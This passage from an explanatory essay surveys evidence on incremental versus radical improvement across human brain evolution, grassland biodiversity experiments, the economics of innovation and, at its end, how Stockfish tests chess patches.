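| *Homo erectus* | 62 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 |
| Modern humans | 86 (counted) |

Every figure in the table except the last is a prediction. Herculano-Houzel estimated the extinct species' neuron counts from the size of their skulls, assuming that they followed the primate pattern, so these numbers can't be used to test that assumption. They do suggest that the number of neurons rose through several intermediate stages.

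An older difference gave primates an advantage over many other mammals. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, because the neurons also get bigger. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only 10 or 11 times as large. A rodent brain the size of a human one would have about 12 billion neurons. Humans inherited the primates' efficient packing and extended it to a brain that uses around 516 kilocalories a day. Herculano-Houzel suggests that cooking gave humans enough energy to support such a brain.

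### Differences in wiring

Two brains can have similar numbers of cells but connect them differently. *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* reports Holloway's view that reorganisation has been at least as important as growth to the brain's evolution.

*Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* (Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues, 2025) compared brain scans of 30 humans, 23 chimpanzees and 8 macaques. The researchers described each point on the brain's surface by its connections to 18 bundles of nerve fibres that all three species share, then looked for points in the human brain without a close match in the other two species. Many of the differences that set humans apart from both species were in temporal and parietal areas, which are involved in language and social thinking. The arcuate fascicle, a bundle important for language, extended much further into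 the middle temporal lobe in humans. Its extension into the frontal lobe was partly present in chimpanzees but absent in macaques. The researchers conclude that the changes came in steps and that no single evolutionary event explains human behaviour.

Better scans then made one of these differences look less absolute. *Long arcuate fascicle in wild and captive chimpanzees* (Becker, Eichner and colleagues, 2025) examined the brains of 20 dead chimpanzees in up to 46 times as much detail as earlier studies. A statistical tracing method found the middle temporal connection in all 20, though a simpler one found it in only 8. In the left hemisphere, the chimpanzees' connection to the upper temporal lobe was typically 14 times as strong as the middle one. In humans, the middle connection was about 6 times as strong as the upper one. The ratio therefore differs about 90-fold between the species,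 although strength here means the number of paths the software traced, which isn't a count of nerve fibres.

Becker and colleagues infer that evolution strengthened an existing connection rather than creating a new one. That favours Hanson's view, but a 90-fold change in the balance between two connections could alter what the system does as much as a new connection would. Whether such a change counts as new architecture is partly a matter of definition. A strong connection is also not enough for language. *Evolutionary Convergence of the Arcuate Fasciculus in Marmosets and Humans* found that the link between this bundle and one frontal language area is stronger in marmosets, which are small monkeys, than in macaques.

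### Genes that only humans have

The human neocortex, the outer part of the brain responsible for much of our thinking, is three times as large as a chimpanzee's, according to *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*. Several genes found only in humans may have contributed to this growth.

Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues (2022), in *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, tested one of them, *ARHGAP11B*, in organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Adding the gene to cells in chimpanzee organoids doubled the proportion of those cells' offspring that were basal progenitors, a type of cell that divides to produce neurons. When the researchers blocked the gene's effect in human organoids, basal progenitors fell to the chimpanzee level.

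The history of *ARHGAP11B* resembles the evolution of citrate use in Lenski's bacteria. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* explains that the gene began as a partial copy of another gene about 5 million years ago. The copy had no effect on the number of progenitors until a single DNA letter changed from C to G. That change made cells cut 55 letters out of the gene's RNA, so they made a different protein from it.

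So a tiny change to DNA can have a large effect on how a brain develops, and we can't infer that the brain improved gradually just because its genetic changes were small. But the organoid experiment measured one type of cell over a few days, in tissue with no senses or behaviour, so it doesn't show that changing one DNA letter tripled the neocortex.

Many other changes could have contributed. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* counts at least five families of duplicated genes that researchers have linked to the growth of the frontal cortex. In *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution*, Schütze, Kolodziejczyk and colleagues (2026) compared one kind of basal progenitor from humans and other apes. They found 599 stretches of DNA that may control genes and were more accessible in the human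 cells. They also found 939 genes whose activity differed between humans and chimpanzees. Some of these differences may have no important effect.

Disabling a piece of DNA can also mislead us about its role in human evolution, because a piece can be essential even if changes to it contributed little. In *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*, Tan, Higgins and colleagues (2025) studied a 442-letter sequence that all mammals have but that has changed quickly in humans. Mice without it became less flexible in their thinking, yet the human and chimpanzee versions had only subtly different effects on developing neurons. According to *Duplicate, diversify, repeat* (Egyes and Gokhman, 2026), biologists still poorly understand which genetic changes enabled the cortex to expand.

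### Accumulated culture

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans succeed mainly because they inherit an enormous stock of know-how that no individual could have invented, and less because of individual intelligence. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian outback in 1861 in an area where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate a local fern called nardoo but didn't know how to prepare it safely. Henrich also cites experiments in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from a demonstration.

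Hanson gives a similar account. People learn a skill by watching someone, matching the person's movements to their own and then carrying them out. Speech helps them do this. He thinks modest improvements in these abilities took our ancestors past the threshold at which culture could accumulate.

A simple model shows how that could work. Suppose each generation retains a fraction *r* of the skills it inherits and invents *a* new ones. Existing skills also help people invent, adding a further fraction *b* of the current stock. If *r* + *b* is less than 1, the number of skills levels off at

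*a* / (1 − *r* − *b*).

With one new invention per generation and *b* = 0.05, a group that retains 90% of its skills ends up with 20 skills, and one that retains 94% ends up with 100. At 95% or more, the number of skills grows without limit. A small improvement in learning near this threshold can therefore have a very large effect, even though each generation adds only a little.

The timing fits this explanation fairly well. Brains reached roughly their modern size hundreds of thousands of years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and most technology is much newer. Most of what people can now do must therefore have come from accumulated knowledge rather than larger brains. This doesn't explain how our ancestors reached the threshold, though. Hanson acknowledges that people have found it hard to teach culture to chimpanzees, so some biological difference matters. The linguists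 Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky think that a small genetic change gave humans the ability to combine words into nested structures, which would be an important new mental operation. Current comparisons of brains can't rule that out.

Modest changes to the brain could have had large and rapid consequences, so human success doesn't prove that the brain needed a major redesign. How sudden those consequences look depends on the timescale. In the model, a group that retains 96% of its skills eventually adds about 1% to its stock of skills each generation, which doubles the stock in about 70 generations, or about 1,750 years. That doubling would look almost instantaneous in the fossil record, but people alive at the time wouldn't have noticed much change.

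## Do ecosystems work better because of many species or a few dominant ones?

An ecosystem consists of the organisms living in a place and the soil, water and air they use. Natural selection improves organisms because they reproduce and their offspring resemble them, but ecosystems such as meadows don't reproduce, and no general process keeps the ones that work best. A new species can spread through a meadow even if it makes most of the other plants there grow less well.

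Ecologists measure particular functions, such as how much plant matter grows in a year or how steady growth is from year to year. An ecosystem "improves" only in the sense that one of these measurements rises. Most experiments compare plots with different numbers of species side by side, which shows how much the species contribute to a function but not how an ecosystem came to have them.

### The Cedar Creek and Jena experiments

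In May 1994, researchers at Cedar Creek in Minnesota sowed 168 plots, each 9 metres square, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 plant species. They chose each plot's species at random from a pool of 18, which included grasses, legumes (plants of the pea family) and other wildflowers. Each level of diversity had at least 29 plots, so the results didn't depend on a single combination of species. *Diversity and Productivity in a Long-Term Grassland Experiment* (Tilman, Reich and colleagues, 2001) reported the first seven years.

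In 1999 and 2000, the 16-species plots had 2.7 to 2.9 times as much plant matter as the average single-species plot. That comparison overstates the mixtures' advantage, because the average includes species that grow badly at Cedar Creek. The 16-species plots had 39% more plant matter above ground than the best single species, and 42% more with roots included.

At first, the gains flattened quickly as the number of species rose. By 2000, they were almost linear from two species upwards, and 16-species plots had 22% more growth above ground than 8-species plots, though this is only about 2.5% for each additional species. *Impacts of biodiversity loss escalate through time as redundancy fades* (2012) also found that in two experiments that had run for at least 13 years, the effect of diversity grew over time and flattened less as species were added.

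*Linking biodiversity and ecosystems* reports that BIODEPTH, an experiment at eight European sites, found a log-linear curve, in which each doubling of the number of species adds the same amount of growth. Going from one species to two therefore adds as much growth as going from eight to sixteen.

The Jena Experiment began in 2002 on a former arable field in Germany. *Effects of species diversity on trait expression* describes its 82 plots, which had 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 60 species. The researchers also varied the number of plant types (grasses, legumes, tall herbs and small herbs) to separate the effect of more species from that of more types. A smaller experiment at the site used only nine species, all of which often dominate Central European meadows. *Linking plant diversity–productivity relationships to plant functional traits of dominant species* reports that plots with more of these species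 still produced more plant matter after 15 years. So a mixture can produce more even when every species in it is a strong competitor.

Diversity can also make growth steadier. Ecologists often measure stability as average growth divided by its standard deviation over time. If 16 species had equal average growth and varied independently, their good and bad years would partly cancel out, and their total growth would be four times as stable as that of any one species. The gain is smaller in real ecosystems because a drought tends to harm many species at once. At Jena, the link between diversity and stability grew stronger over the years, according to *Biodiversity–stability relationships strengthen over time in a long-term grassland experiment*.

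Some species at Cedar Creek contributed more than others. Tilman and colleagues found that growth above ground depended most on how many of the 9 to 13 most abundant species a plot had received. Total plant matter, including roots, depended most on the four most abundant species.

Two types of plant were especially important. Legumes carry bacteria that turn nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use, and Cedar Creek's soil has little nitrogen. Warm-season grasses build large root systems. After statistical adjustment, plots with neither type had 342 grams of plant matter per square metre in 2000. Plots with only legumes had 564 grams, those with only warm-season grasses had 832, and those with both had 1,234.

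Whether the two types helped each other depends on whether their separate effects should be added or multiplied. The plots produced more than the 1,054 grams predicted by adding the separate gains, though the difference was statistically borderline. They produced less than the roughly 1,370 grams predicted by multiplying the separate improvement factors.

### Complementarity and selection

A mixture of species can outgrow the average of those species grown alone for two reasons. The species may use different resources or help each other, as legumes do when they enrich the soil. Or the mixture may happen to include one very productive species, which then takes over. In 2001 the ecologists Michel Loreau and Andy Hector published a way to divide the gain into a complementarity effect (the first reason) and a selection effect (the second).

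Their method starts with each species' relative yield, which is its yield in the mixture divided by its yield when grown alone. If a species makes up half of the seeds and nothing else changes, its relative yield should be 0.5. Let ΔRY be the difference between the actual and expected relative yields, *M* the yield when grown alone, and *N* the number of species. Then

complementarity = *N* × average ΔRY × average *M*

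selection = *N* × covariance of ΔRY and *M*.

Complementarity is positive when species in a mixture do better than expected on average, with each species' gain measured relative to its yield when grown alone. Selection is positive when the species that are most productive alone also gain the most in the mixture.

Suppose species A yields 400 grams alone and species B yields 200. A half-and-half mixture should yield 200 grams of A and 100 of B, but it yields 300 of A and 100 of B, a gain of 100 grams. The expected relative yield of each species is 0.5. A's is 0.75 and B's is 0.5, so the average ΔRY is 0.125. The average yield alone is 300 grams, so complementarity is 2 × 0.125 × 300 = 75 grams. The covariance between ΔRY and yield alone is 12.5, so selection is 2 × 12.5 = 25 grams.

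The table compares this mixture with two others that have the same total yield.

| Yield of A in the mixture | Yield of B in the mixture | Total gain | Complementarity | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 400 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 250 | 150 | 100 | 112.5 | −12.5 |

In the second mixture, A has driven out B, and the whole gain comes from selection. In the third, the less productive species gains proportionally more than its rival, so selection is negative. When Loreau and Hector applied their method to real plots in BIODEPTH, selection was negative at some sites and positive at others, averaging zero, while complementarity was positive overall.

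Despite its name, a large complementarity effect doesn't show that many species contributed. In the first mixture, A produced the entire gain and B grew exactly as expected, yet the method classes three-quarters of the gain as complementarity. All three mixtures yield 400 grams, no more than a field of A alone.

The method can also attribute gains to complementarity when one species would have done better without the other. Tao, Nock and colleagues (2025), in *Partitioning changes in ecosystem productivity by effects of species interactions*, simulated forests of aspen and spruce. At 40 years old, a half-and-half forest held 84.5 cubic metres of wood per hectare, compared with an expected 68.8. Loreau and Hector's formula attributes about 44% of that gain to complementarity. But the same number of aspens without any spruces would have held 97 cubic metres per hectare. Aspen gained mainly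 because spruce is a weaker competitor than other aspens.

Tao and colleagues propose a method that tries to separate competition from real benefits between species. Using it on 15 pairs of grassland plants, they attributed 60% of the gain to such benefits, while the older method gave a figure of 84% for complementarity. The journal *eLife* rated the study's evidence inadequate. The aspen example is still a good reason for caution, since it relies only on the simulated yields and not on the new method.

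### Evidence across many experiments

Cedar Creek had unusually large gains. *Impacts of plant diversity on biomass production increase through time* (2007) combined 44 experiments and found that mixtures produced 1.7 times as much plant matter as single species did on average. The mixtures beat the best single species in only 12% of the experiments, though this became more likely the longer an experiment ran. At Cedar Creek, few diverse plots beat the best single-species plot in 1997, but about half of the 16-species plots did in 1999 and 2000.

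A much larger meta-analysis found smaller gains, partly because most of its mixtures had few species. *Meta-analysis reveals global variations in plant diversity effects on productivity* (Chen, Xiao and Chen, 2025) examined 452 experiments, in which mixtures averaged 2.6 species and grew 15.2% more than single species. Complementarity accounted for 65.6% of the gain and selection for 34.4%, and complementarity increased over time while selection decreased.

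Complementarity was also the larger effect in the latest synthesis, *Biodiversity effects under climate extremes intensify with aridity in grasslands* (Sasaki, Hoss and colleagues, 2026), which used data from 51 grassland and 24 forest experiments. Complementarity was generally positive, whereas selection was positive in some experiments and negative in others. Long dry spells strengthened complementarity in the drier grasslands, but in wetter ones they strengthened selection and weakened complementarity.

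Some experiments show the opposite. *Diversity in Resource Use Strategies Promotes Productivity* reports that selection accounted for 77% of the gain in one set of young planted forests. This may be partly because the forests were young, since fast-growing trees can dominate a plantation before slower ones catch up.

Looking at each species separately helps show how many are responsible for the gain. Zheng, Barry and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of plant diversity on productivity strengthen over time*, did this for 65 experiments. In most mixtures that outperformed their species' average, either all the species grew better than expected or about half did while the others grew worse. The species that improved most typically supplied more than half of the mixture's proportional gain, regardless of how many others improved. In grasslands, the species that gained most were fast-growing plants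 at first and later slower-growing ones that cope better when nutrients and light are scarce. A single year's results can therefore make a mixture look more dependent on one species than it is over a decade.

### Dominant species in natural grasslands

Experimenters usually sow similar amounts of each species and remove weeds, but in a natural grassland a few species usually make up most of the vegetation. *Selection is more important than complementarity in global grasslands* applied the same division to natural grasslands and found that selection predicted plant growth and ground cover better than complementarity did. The dominant species accounted for most of the selection effect, which didn't depend on how many species were present. Less common species accounted for most of the complementarity.

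Experiments that remove plants by hand give more direct evidence. *Biodiversity loss disrupts seasonal carbon dynamics in a species-rich temperate grassland* describes two experiments that ran for more than six years in a natural meadow. Removing the dominant species substantially reduced the meadow's functioning above ground.

Dominant species also mattered most in a severe drought experiment in Inner Mongolia, which Journal of Ecology Blog's *Mass outweighs diversity* (2026) describes. Researchers kept 66% of the growing season's rain off plots in two grasslands for two years, then measured plant growth and nutrients. The result seems to conflict with Sasaki and colleagues' finding that diversity helps most when dry grasslands suffer drought. But the data Sasaki's team used included few Asian grasslands and few of the driest ones, and came from sown mixtures rather than natural vegetation.

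The sown experiments test what happens when species are missing at random. In nature, rare species are usually more likely to disappear than dominant ones, so losing half the species in a meadow would probably reduce growth by less than the Cedar Creek results suggest, at least at first. The evidence suggests that a few species produce most of the plant growth in any one place and year, while many others add smaller amounts or become important later.

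### Keystone species and ecosystem engineers

A species can also have a large effect without being common. In 1963 the ecologist Robert Paine began removing the sea star *Pisaster ochraceus* from a stretch of rocky shore in Washington State. The sea star eats mussels, which otherwise crowd out most competitors for space on the rock. In 1966 Paine reported that the number of species there had fallen from 15 to 8. He later called such animals keystone species.

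Mary Power and colleagues (1996) proposed a measure that distinguishes keystone species from dominant ones. It is the proportional change in some feature of the ecosystem when a species disappears, divided by that species' share of the total living matter. If a species with 1% of the living matter disappears and the number of other species halves, its score is 0.5/0.01 = 50. A species with half of the living matter and the same effect scores 1.

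The effect of a keystone species depends on its surroundings. Bruce Menge and colleagues (1994) repeated Paine's experiment on the Oregon coast and found that the same sea star strongly affected mussels where waves were heavy but had much weaker effects in sheltered places. The result also depends on which species are counted. Paine counted those living on the rock surface, but mussel beds shelter hundreds of kinds of small animals and algae, so a shore without sea stars can have fewer species on the rock and still have many among the mussels.

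Mussels are ecosystem engineers, a term Clive Jones, John Lawton and Moshe Shachak introduced in 1994 for organisms that physically change their surroundings and so alter the resources available to others. Beavers are the best-known example. Their dams turn parts of streams into ponds, which become meadows after the beavers leave. Justin Wright and colleagues (2002) found that beavers in New York's Adirondack region increased the number of non-woody plant species along streams by more than a third. Many of those plants grew in beaver meadows but nowhere else beside the streams. The increase required both the beavers, which created the habitat, and the many species that moved into it.

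### How early photosynthesis changed the atmosphere

The largest change of this kind came from cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. Earlier forms of photosynthesis needed substances such as hydrogen, sulphide or dissolved iron, which are scarce in most places. Water is nearly everywhere, so the new method allowed far more growth.

Part of the innovation was that cyanobacteria connect two kinds of light-capturing machinery in series, while other photosynthetic bacteria have only one kind or the other. This arrangement, together with a new component containing manganese, lets cyanobacteria pull electrons out of water. Biologists still disagree about how both kinds of machinery ended up in the same cell.

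Before about 2.4 billion years ago, the air contained less than a hundred-thousandth of today's oxygen, judging by the sulphur in ancient rocks. Oxygen then rose permanently above that level, in what geologists call the Great Oxidation Event. Oxygen was poisonous to many existing microbes, but cells that use it can get around 15 times as much usable energy from sugar as cells that rely on fermentation. The bacteria that became mitochondria were among the cells that used oxygen.

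Geologists disagree about how long oxygen took to accumulate in the atmosphere after cyanobacteria began producing it. Some chemical traces suggest that cyanobacteria were producing oxygen as early as 3 billion years ago, but some researchers think they evolved shortly before atmospheric oxygen rose. If the earlier date is right, volcanic gases and dissolved iron consumed the oxygen for hundreds of millions of years before much of it built up in the air. Even after the rise, oxygen probably stayed well below today's level for more than a billion years.

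## How much economic and technological growth comes from small improvements?

Unlike an ecosystem, an economy has people who set out to improve it and firms that record what they spend. Economists usually measure the improvement as productivity, the amount people produce from a given quantity of labour, equipment and materials. It is hard to work out how much of the growth in productivity came from large inventions, such as the steam engine, and how much came from later work by engineers and managers. In the 1960s two economists tried to do this for individual industries, where the records were good enough to trace savings to their causes.

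### Rayon plants and oil refineries

Hollander (1965), in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, studied the plants where DuPont made rayon, an artificial fibre. DuPont gave him free access to thirty years of detailed cost records and to staff who knew the plants. Technical change explained a very high proportion of the gain in efficiency. Hollander classed each change as major or minor by how hard it would have been for skilled engineers to develop, and minor changes produced most of the savings at nearly all the plants. These savings weren't necessarily small, because a change that is easy to develop can still save a lot of money. Hollander also thought that minor changes would eventually run out without an occasional major one.

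*Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (Enos, 1962) examines cracking, in which refiners make petrol by splitting the large molecules in heavy oil. Standard Oil of Indiana introduced the first commercially successful method, William Burton's process, in 1913. It used heat and pressure, and workers had to shut down the equipment every day or so to clean it. In the early 1920s, continuous processes such as Tube and Tank removed the need for these frequent shutdowns. In 1936 Eugene Houdry added a catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction. Fluid catalytic cracking, introduced in 1942, used a powdered catalyst that flows like a liquid.

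Enos divided each process's history into two phases. The alpha phase runs from the invention to the first commercial plant. The beta phase covers all later improvements, including larger units, advances borrowed from other industries and growing skill in running the plant. He then compared the inputs each process needed at the start and end of its beta phase to produce enough fuel for 100,000 ton-miles of transport.

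Burton's process needed 56 hours of labour in 1913 and only 9.1 by 1922. The first Tube and Tank plant needed 12.3 hours, more than the improved version of Burton's process that it replaced, but refiners cut this to 4.4 by 1938. Houdry's process started at 4.7 hours. Fluid cracking started at 0.8 hours in 1942 and reached 0.4 by 1955. The table uses Enos's figures to divide the total saving in each input by log share.

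| Input | Total reduction, 1913–1955 | Share from refining a process | Share from switching to a new process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 140-fold | 72% | 28% |
| Fuel | 13-fold | 80% | 20% |
| Raw material | 3.9-fold | 98% | 2% |
| Capital | 2.6-fold | 49% | 51% |

Enos concluded that improving a process (the beta phase) mattered as much economically as introducing it (the alpha phase), and that inputs seemed to fall more when refiners improved a process than when they replaced it. The table probably understates the savings from improvements. Enos had no figures for improvements to Houdry's process after it started, so the table counts any savings from them as part of the switch to fluid cracking. His capital figures are also in current dollars, and construction costs more than doubled between 1942 and 1955. After a rough adjustment for those costs, the share of the capital saving due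 to improvements rises to about three-quarters.

But the calculation starts with the first cracking plant, so it doesn't count the gains from cracking itself. The beta phase also includes any later change to a process, however large. And a new process may be important because of the improvements it makes possible rather than because of its first plant. *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology* describes fluid cracking as no more profitable to run in 1942 than the processes already in use. It took fifty years of improvements, none as brilliant as the original idea, to realise its potential.

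### Improving products and replacing them

Rayon and petrol may not be typical of the whole economy. In *How Destructive is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019) estimated the sources of productivity growth across nearly all private nonfarm businesses in the United States from 1983 to 2013. They distinguished three ways a firm can innovate: improving its own products, taking over a rival's market with a better version of the rival's product (creative destruction), and creating a new kind of product.

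Garcia-Macia and colleagues had census data on employment at every firm but not on its products, so they had to infer innovations from changes in jobs. A firm that captures a rival's product usually gains many workers at once while the rival loses many, whereas a firm that improves its own product usually grows only a little. They built a model economy with all three kinds of innovation and adjusted how often each occurred until the model roughly matched the real economy on measures such as job creation, firm size and the number of firms closing.

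Real firms had many more small changes in employment than a model with only creative destruction would produce. In 2003–2013, 36% of job creation came from firms that grew less than threefold in five years. Even the fitted model produced only 21%, which suggests it still contains too much creative destruction. The first two columns of figures below give the main estimates of each channel's share of productivity growth.

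| Source of growth | 1983–1993 | 2003–2013 | 2003–2013, using productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms improving their own products | 59% | 73% | 41% |
| Creative destruction | 28% | 23% | 49% |
| New kinds of product | 13% | 5% | 10% |

The last column shows how much the answer depends on using employment data. When a firm's productivity changes, it may take years to hire or lay off workers in response. Garcia-Macia and colleagues therefore used manufacturing data to estimate how employment would have changed if it depended only on productivity. In this estimate, large job changes were more common, and creative destruction was the largest source of growth. When they measured job changes over one year rather than five, the share of growth from own-product improvements rose to 83%.

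The sources of growth also varied with its speed. In information and communications technology, productivity growth rose from 12% a year in 1983–1993 to 26% in 1993–2003. The estimated share of that growth from creative destruction rose from 17% to 36%, although firms' improvements to their own products still accounted for 61%.

Recent research gives creative destruction a larger role. Jo and Kim (2026) distinguish firms that improve their own products from firms that learn others' technologies and use them to enter new markets, which is creative destruction. In their model, creative destruction contributes more to growth, so the economy slows when innovation shifts away from it. Regressions on US firm data support the model's predictions. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the main estimates above, because improvements to firms' own products could be common enough to supply most growth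 even if each case of creative destruction adds more.

These percentages don't measure how large the innovations were. Garcia-Macia and colleagues assumed that firms' improvements to their own products and creative destruction have the same range of sizes, with an average gain of 7.5% in 1983–1993. In their fitted model, every product improves once every five years, and that step could represent one innovation or a hundred tiny ones.

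An established firm's improvement can also be very large. In a 2017 presentation, Garcia-Macia and colleagues used the Boeing 777's advance over the Boeing 747 as an example of a firm improving its own product, and its advance over the Airbus A340 as an example of creative destruction. The same new aircraft can therefore belong in either category, depending on which older one it replaces.

### How unequal inventions are

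Data on the value of individual inventions pose the most serious challenge to Hanson's claim that most of the value of innovation lies in many small innovations. *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) gives separate figures for the data sets behind Scherer and Harhoff's finding about the top tenth of cases. The most valuable tenth of 772 German patents held 88% of the total value. The top tenth's share was 84% to 93% for patents licensed by American universities, 59% to 62% for high-technology start-ups, and 48% to 55% for new drugs.

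Scherer and Harhoff argue that governments should expect many failures from technology programmes and judge the programmes by their few big successes. They also warn that supporting many projects removes little of the uncertainty about their total value, because one unusually valuable project can still change that total.

A much larger study used the stock market to value patents. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) examined 1.8 million patents granted to American companies between 1926 and 2010. The researchers measured how each company's share price moved relative to the market in the three days starting when it received a patent. In November 2001, for example, Amazon received a patent on using electronic shopping carts to recommend products. Its shares rose 34% in two days, which added $900 million to its market value.

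Most stock price movements have other causes, so Kogan and colleagues estimated how much of each movement was due to the patent. They also scaled up the result because investors had usually expected the patent to be approved, so the price already reflected part of its value. In 1982 dollars, the median patent was worth $3.2 million and the average one $10.4 million. One patent in a hundred was worth more than $121 million. The percentiles they report imply that the most valuable tenth of patents held at least 37% of the total value and the less valuable half held less than 10%.

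Among patents, at least, most inventions are small, but a minority of larger ones account for most of the value. The top 1% of Kogan and colleagues' sample is still about 18,000 patents, so the total value doesn't come mainly from a handful of inventions. A single industry could be very different, because if it has 20 important inventions and the top tenth hold 60% of the value, two inventions account for most of it.

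The stock-market figures also probably exaggerate how unequal the inventions are. The estimated effect of a patent grant on a company's value ranged from 0.11% at the first percentile to 1.07% at the ninety-ninth, a factor of about ten. Between the same percentiles, the dollar values differed by a factor of roughly 10,000. Most of the gap in dollar values must come from differences in company size, since the same percentage gain is worth far more to a giant company than to a small one, and in how many patents a company received on the same day, since the method splits the value equally among them.

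Luck after an invention can also produce unequal returns. Scherer and colleagues tracked 110 technology companies that first sold shares to the public between 1983 and 1986. A $1,000 investment in the software company Adobe grew to $77,565 by the end of 1995, but most of the companies did far worse. Their share prices moved roughly at random from month to month.

Random changes of this kind compound, which widens the gaps between companies. If many companies started out equally valuable and each one's value then typically rose or fell at random by about 15% a month, the top tenth would hold about 61% of the total value after nine years, close to the figure for the start-ups. Scherer and colleagues' more detailed simulations nevertheless suggested that the opportunities had been unequal from the start.

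The degree of inequality also depends on what counts as one invention. Scherer and colleagues point out that patents cover the narrowest subject matter, while several patents may protect one drug. Combining a valuable patent with several nearly worthless ones makes the results less unequal without changing the inventions. Many small improvements never receive patents, including most of the operating skill that Enos counted in the beta phase.

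The money a company earns from an invention can differ greatly from what the invention adds to productivity. Kogan and colleagues note that a patent on a minor advance can be very valuable if it keeps competitors out. Enos considered Houdry's catalytic process the most heroic invention in the history of cracking, and estimated that it earned the company behind it about $39 million. Tube and Tank, one of four similar continuous processes, earned Standard Oil of New Jersey about $300 million. Enos explains that the largest firms can apply an innovation most widely.

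### General-purpose technologies

Some innovations matter mainly because of what other people do with them. In the 1990s the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term general-purpose technology for innovations such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. These technologies spread to many industries, keep improving for a long time, and make innovation in those industries more productive. Improvements in those industries increase demand for better versions of the original technology, which encourages its makers to improve it further.

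The economic historian Joel Mokyr drew a related distinction in 1990 between macroinventions, which are radical new ideas without clear precedent, and microinventions, which are small steps that improve or adapt existing techniques. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 was a macroinvention. It burned so much coal that it was used mainly to pump water out of coal mines, where fuel was cheap. Later engineers improved it until it could power factories and ships.

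Mokyr thought that microinventions account for most gains in productivity, but that they run into diminishing returns unless new macroinventions give people something else to improve. Hollander held a similar view about rayon. In 2025 Mokyr shared the Nobel prize in economics with Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who developed a mathematical theory of growth through creative destruction.

The best-known example of a slow payoff is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. Power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share didn't reach about half until around 1920.

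In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and put the machines that needed the most power nearest the engine. At first, many factories that switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but left the rest of the factory much as it was.

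The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then use lighter single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Owners had little reason to abandon old factories that still worked, so the new layout spread mainly as they built new ones. American manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and David's statistical analysis linked about half of the acceleration to growth in electric motor capacity.

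Electrification supports Mokyr's view that a large innovation can need decades of further work, but some of that work was itself substantial. The new factory layout was an architectural innovation in Henderson and Clark's sense because it connected motors, machines and workers in a new way. Each factory also had to adapt the layout to its own products.

### Dividing the credit

There is no fully objective way to divide the gains between electric motors and the changes that made them useful. Suppose a factory produces 100 units a day. An electric motor alone raises output to 105. A new layout alone adds nothing, because the machines still depend on shafts and belts. Together they raise output to 150.

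If the motor comes first, its log share of the gain is 12% and the layout's is 88%. If the layout comes first, output doesn't rise until the motor arrives, so the motor's share is 100%. Log shares can't show how much each change contributed here, because the value of each depends on the other.

Asking what would be lost without each change doesn't solve the problem either, because the losses add up to 188% of the gain. Removing the motor eliminates the whole gain, and removing the layout eliminates 88% of it. Someone who credits the motor with nearly everything and someone who credits the layout can both be right about what the factory would have lost without each change.

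One compromise is to average a change's contribution over every possible order of making the changes, which game theorists call the Shapley value. This gives the motor 56% of the credit. But the average depends on how finely one divides the other changes. If the new layout counts as nine separate changes, all of which are needed before any of them helps, the motor's share drops to 21%, even though the factory and its output are the same.

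The table for oil refining has the same weakness. It counts the savings after 1942 as refinement of fluid cracking, but refiners couldn't have made those improvements without the fluid process. They might have improved an older process instead, but nobody knows how much that would have saved.

The availability of substitutes also matters. Enos found that inventors devised four similar continuous cracking processes independently or nearly so, and all four reached commercial use within a few years of 1920. To get around Houdry's patents, Standard Oil of New Jersey and its partners developed fluid cracking in six years. If any one of these inventors had been absent, refiners would probably have gotten a similar process only a little later.

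The economic historian Robert Fogel applied this reasoning to American railways in 1964. He asked how much poorer the country would have been in 1890 if it had relied instead on wagons, rivers and canals, and had built some extra canals. He put the loss at less than 5% of national income, far below what many historians had assumed. Critics objected that he had largely ignored the industries and cities that grew because of the railways. Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later estimated a much larger loss, mainly because railways had helped move workers and capital to places where they were more productive.

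## Does software get better through patches or through redesign?

A patch is a small change to an existing program, while a redesign changes how the program's main parts work or fit together. Programmers can run an old program on a new computer, or remove one change and test what is left, whereas nobody can rerun the American economy without railways. Improvement is therefore better documented in some kinds of software than in most industries.

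### How Stockfish tests a patch

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers have been improving since 2008. Its two main parts are a search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, and an evaluation, which scores each position the search reaches.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent scores about 64% on average, counting a draw as half a win. A 2-point lead gives an average score of 50.3%. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a change's share of the total Elo gain is also its log share.

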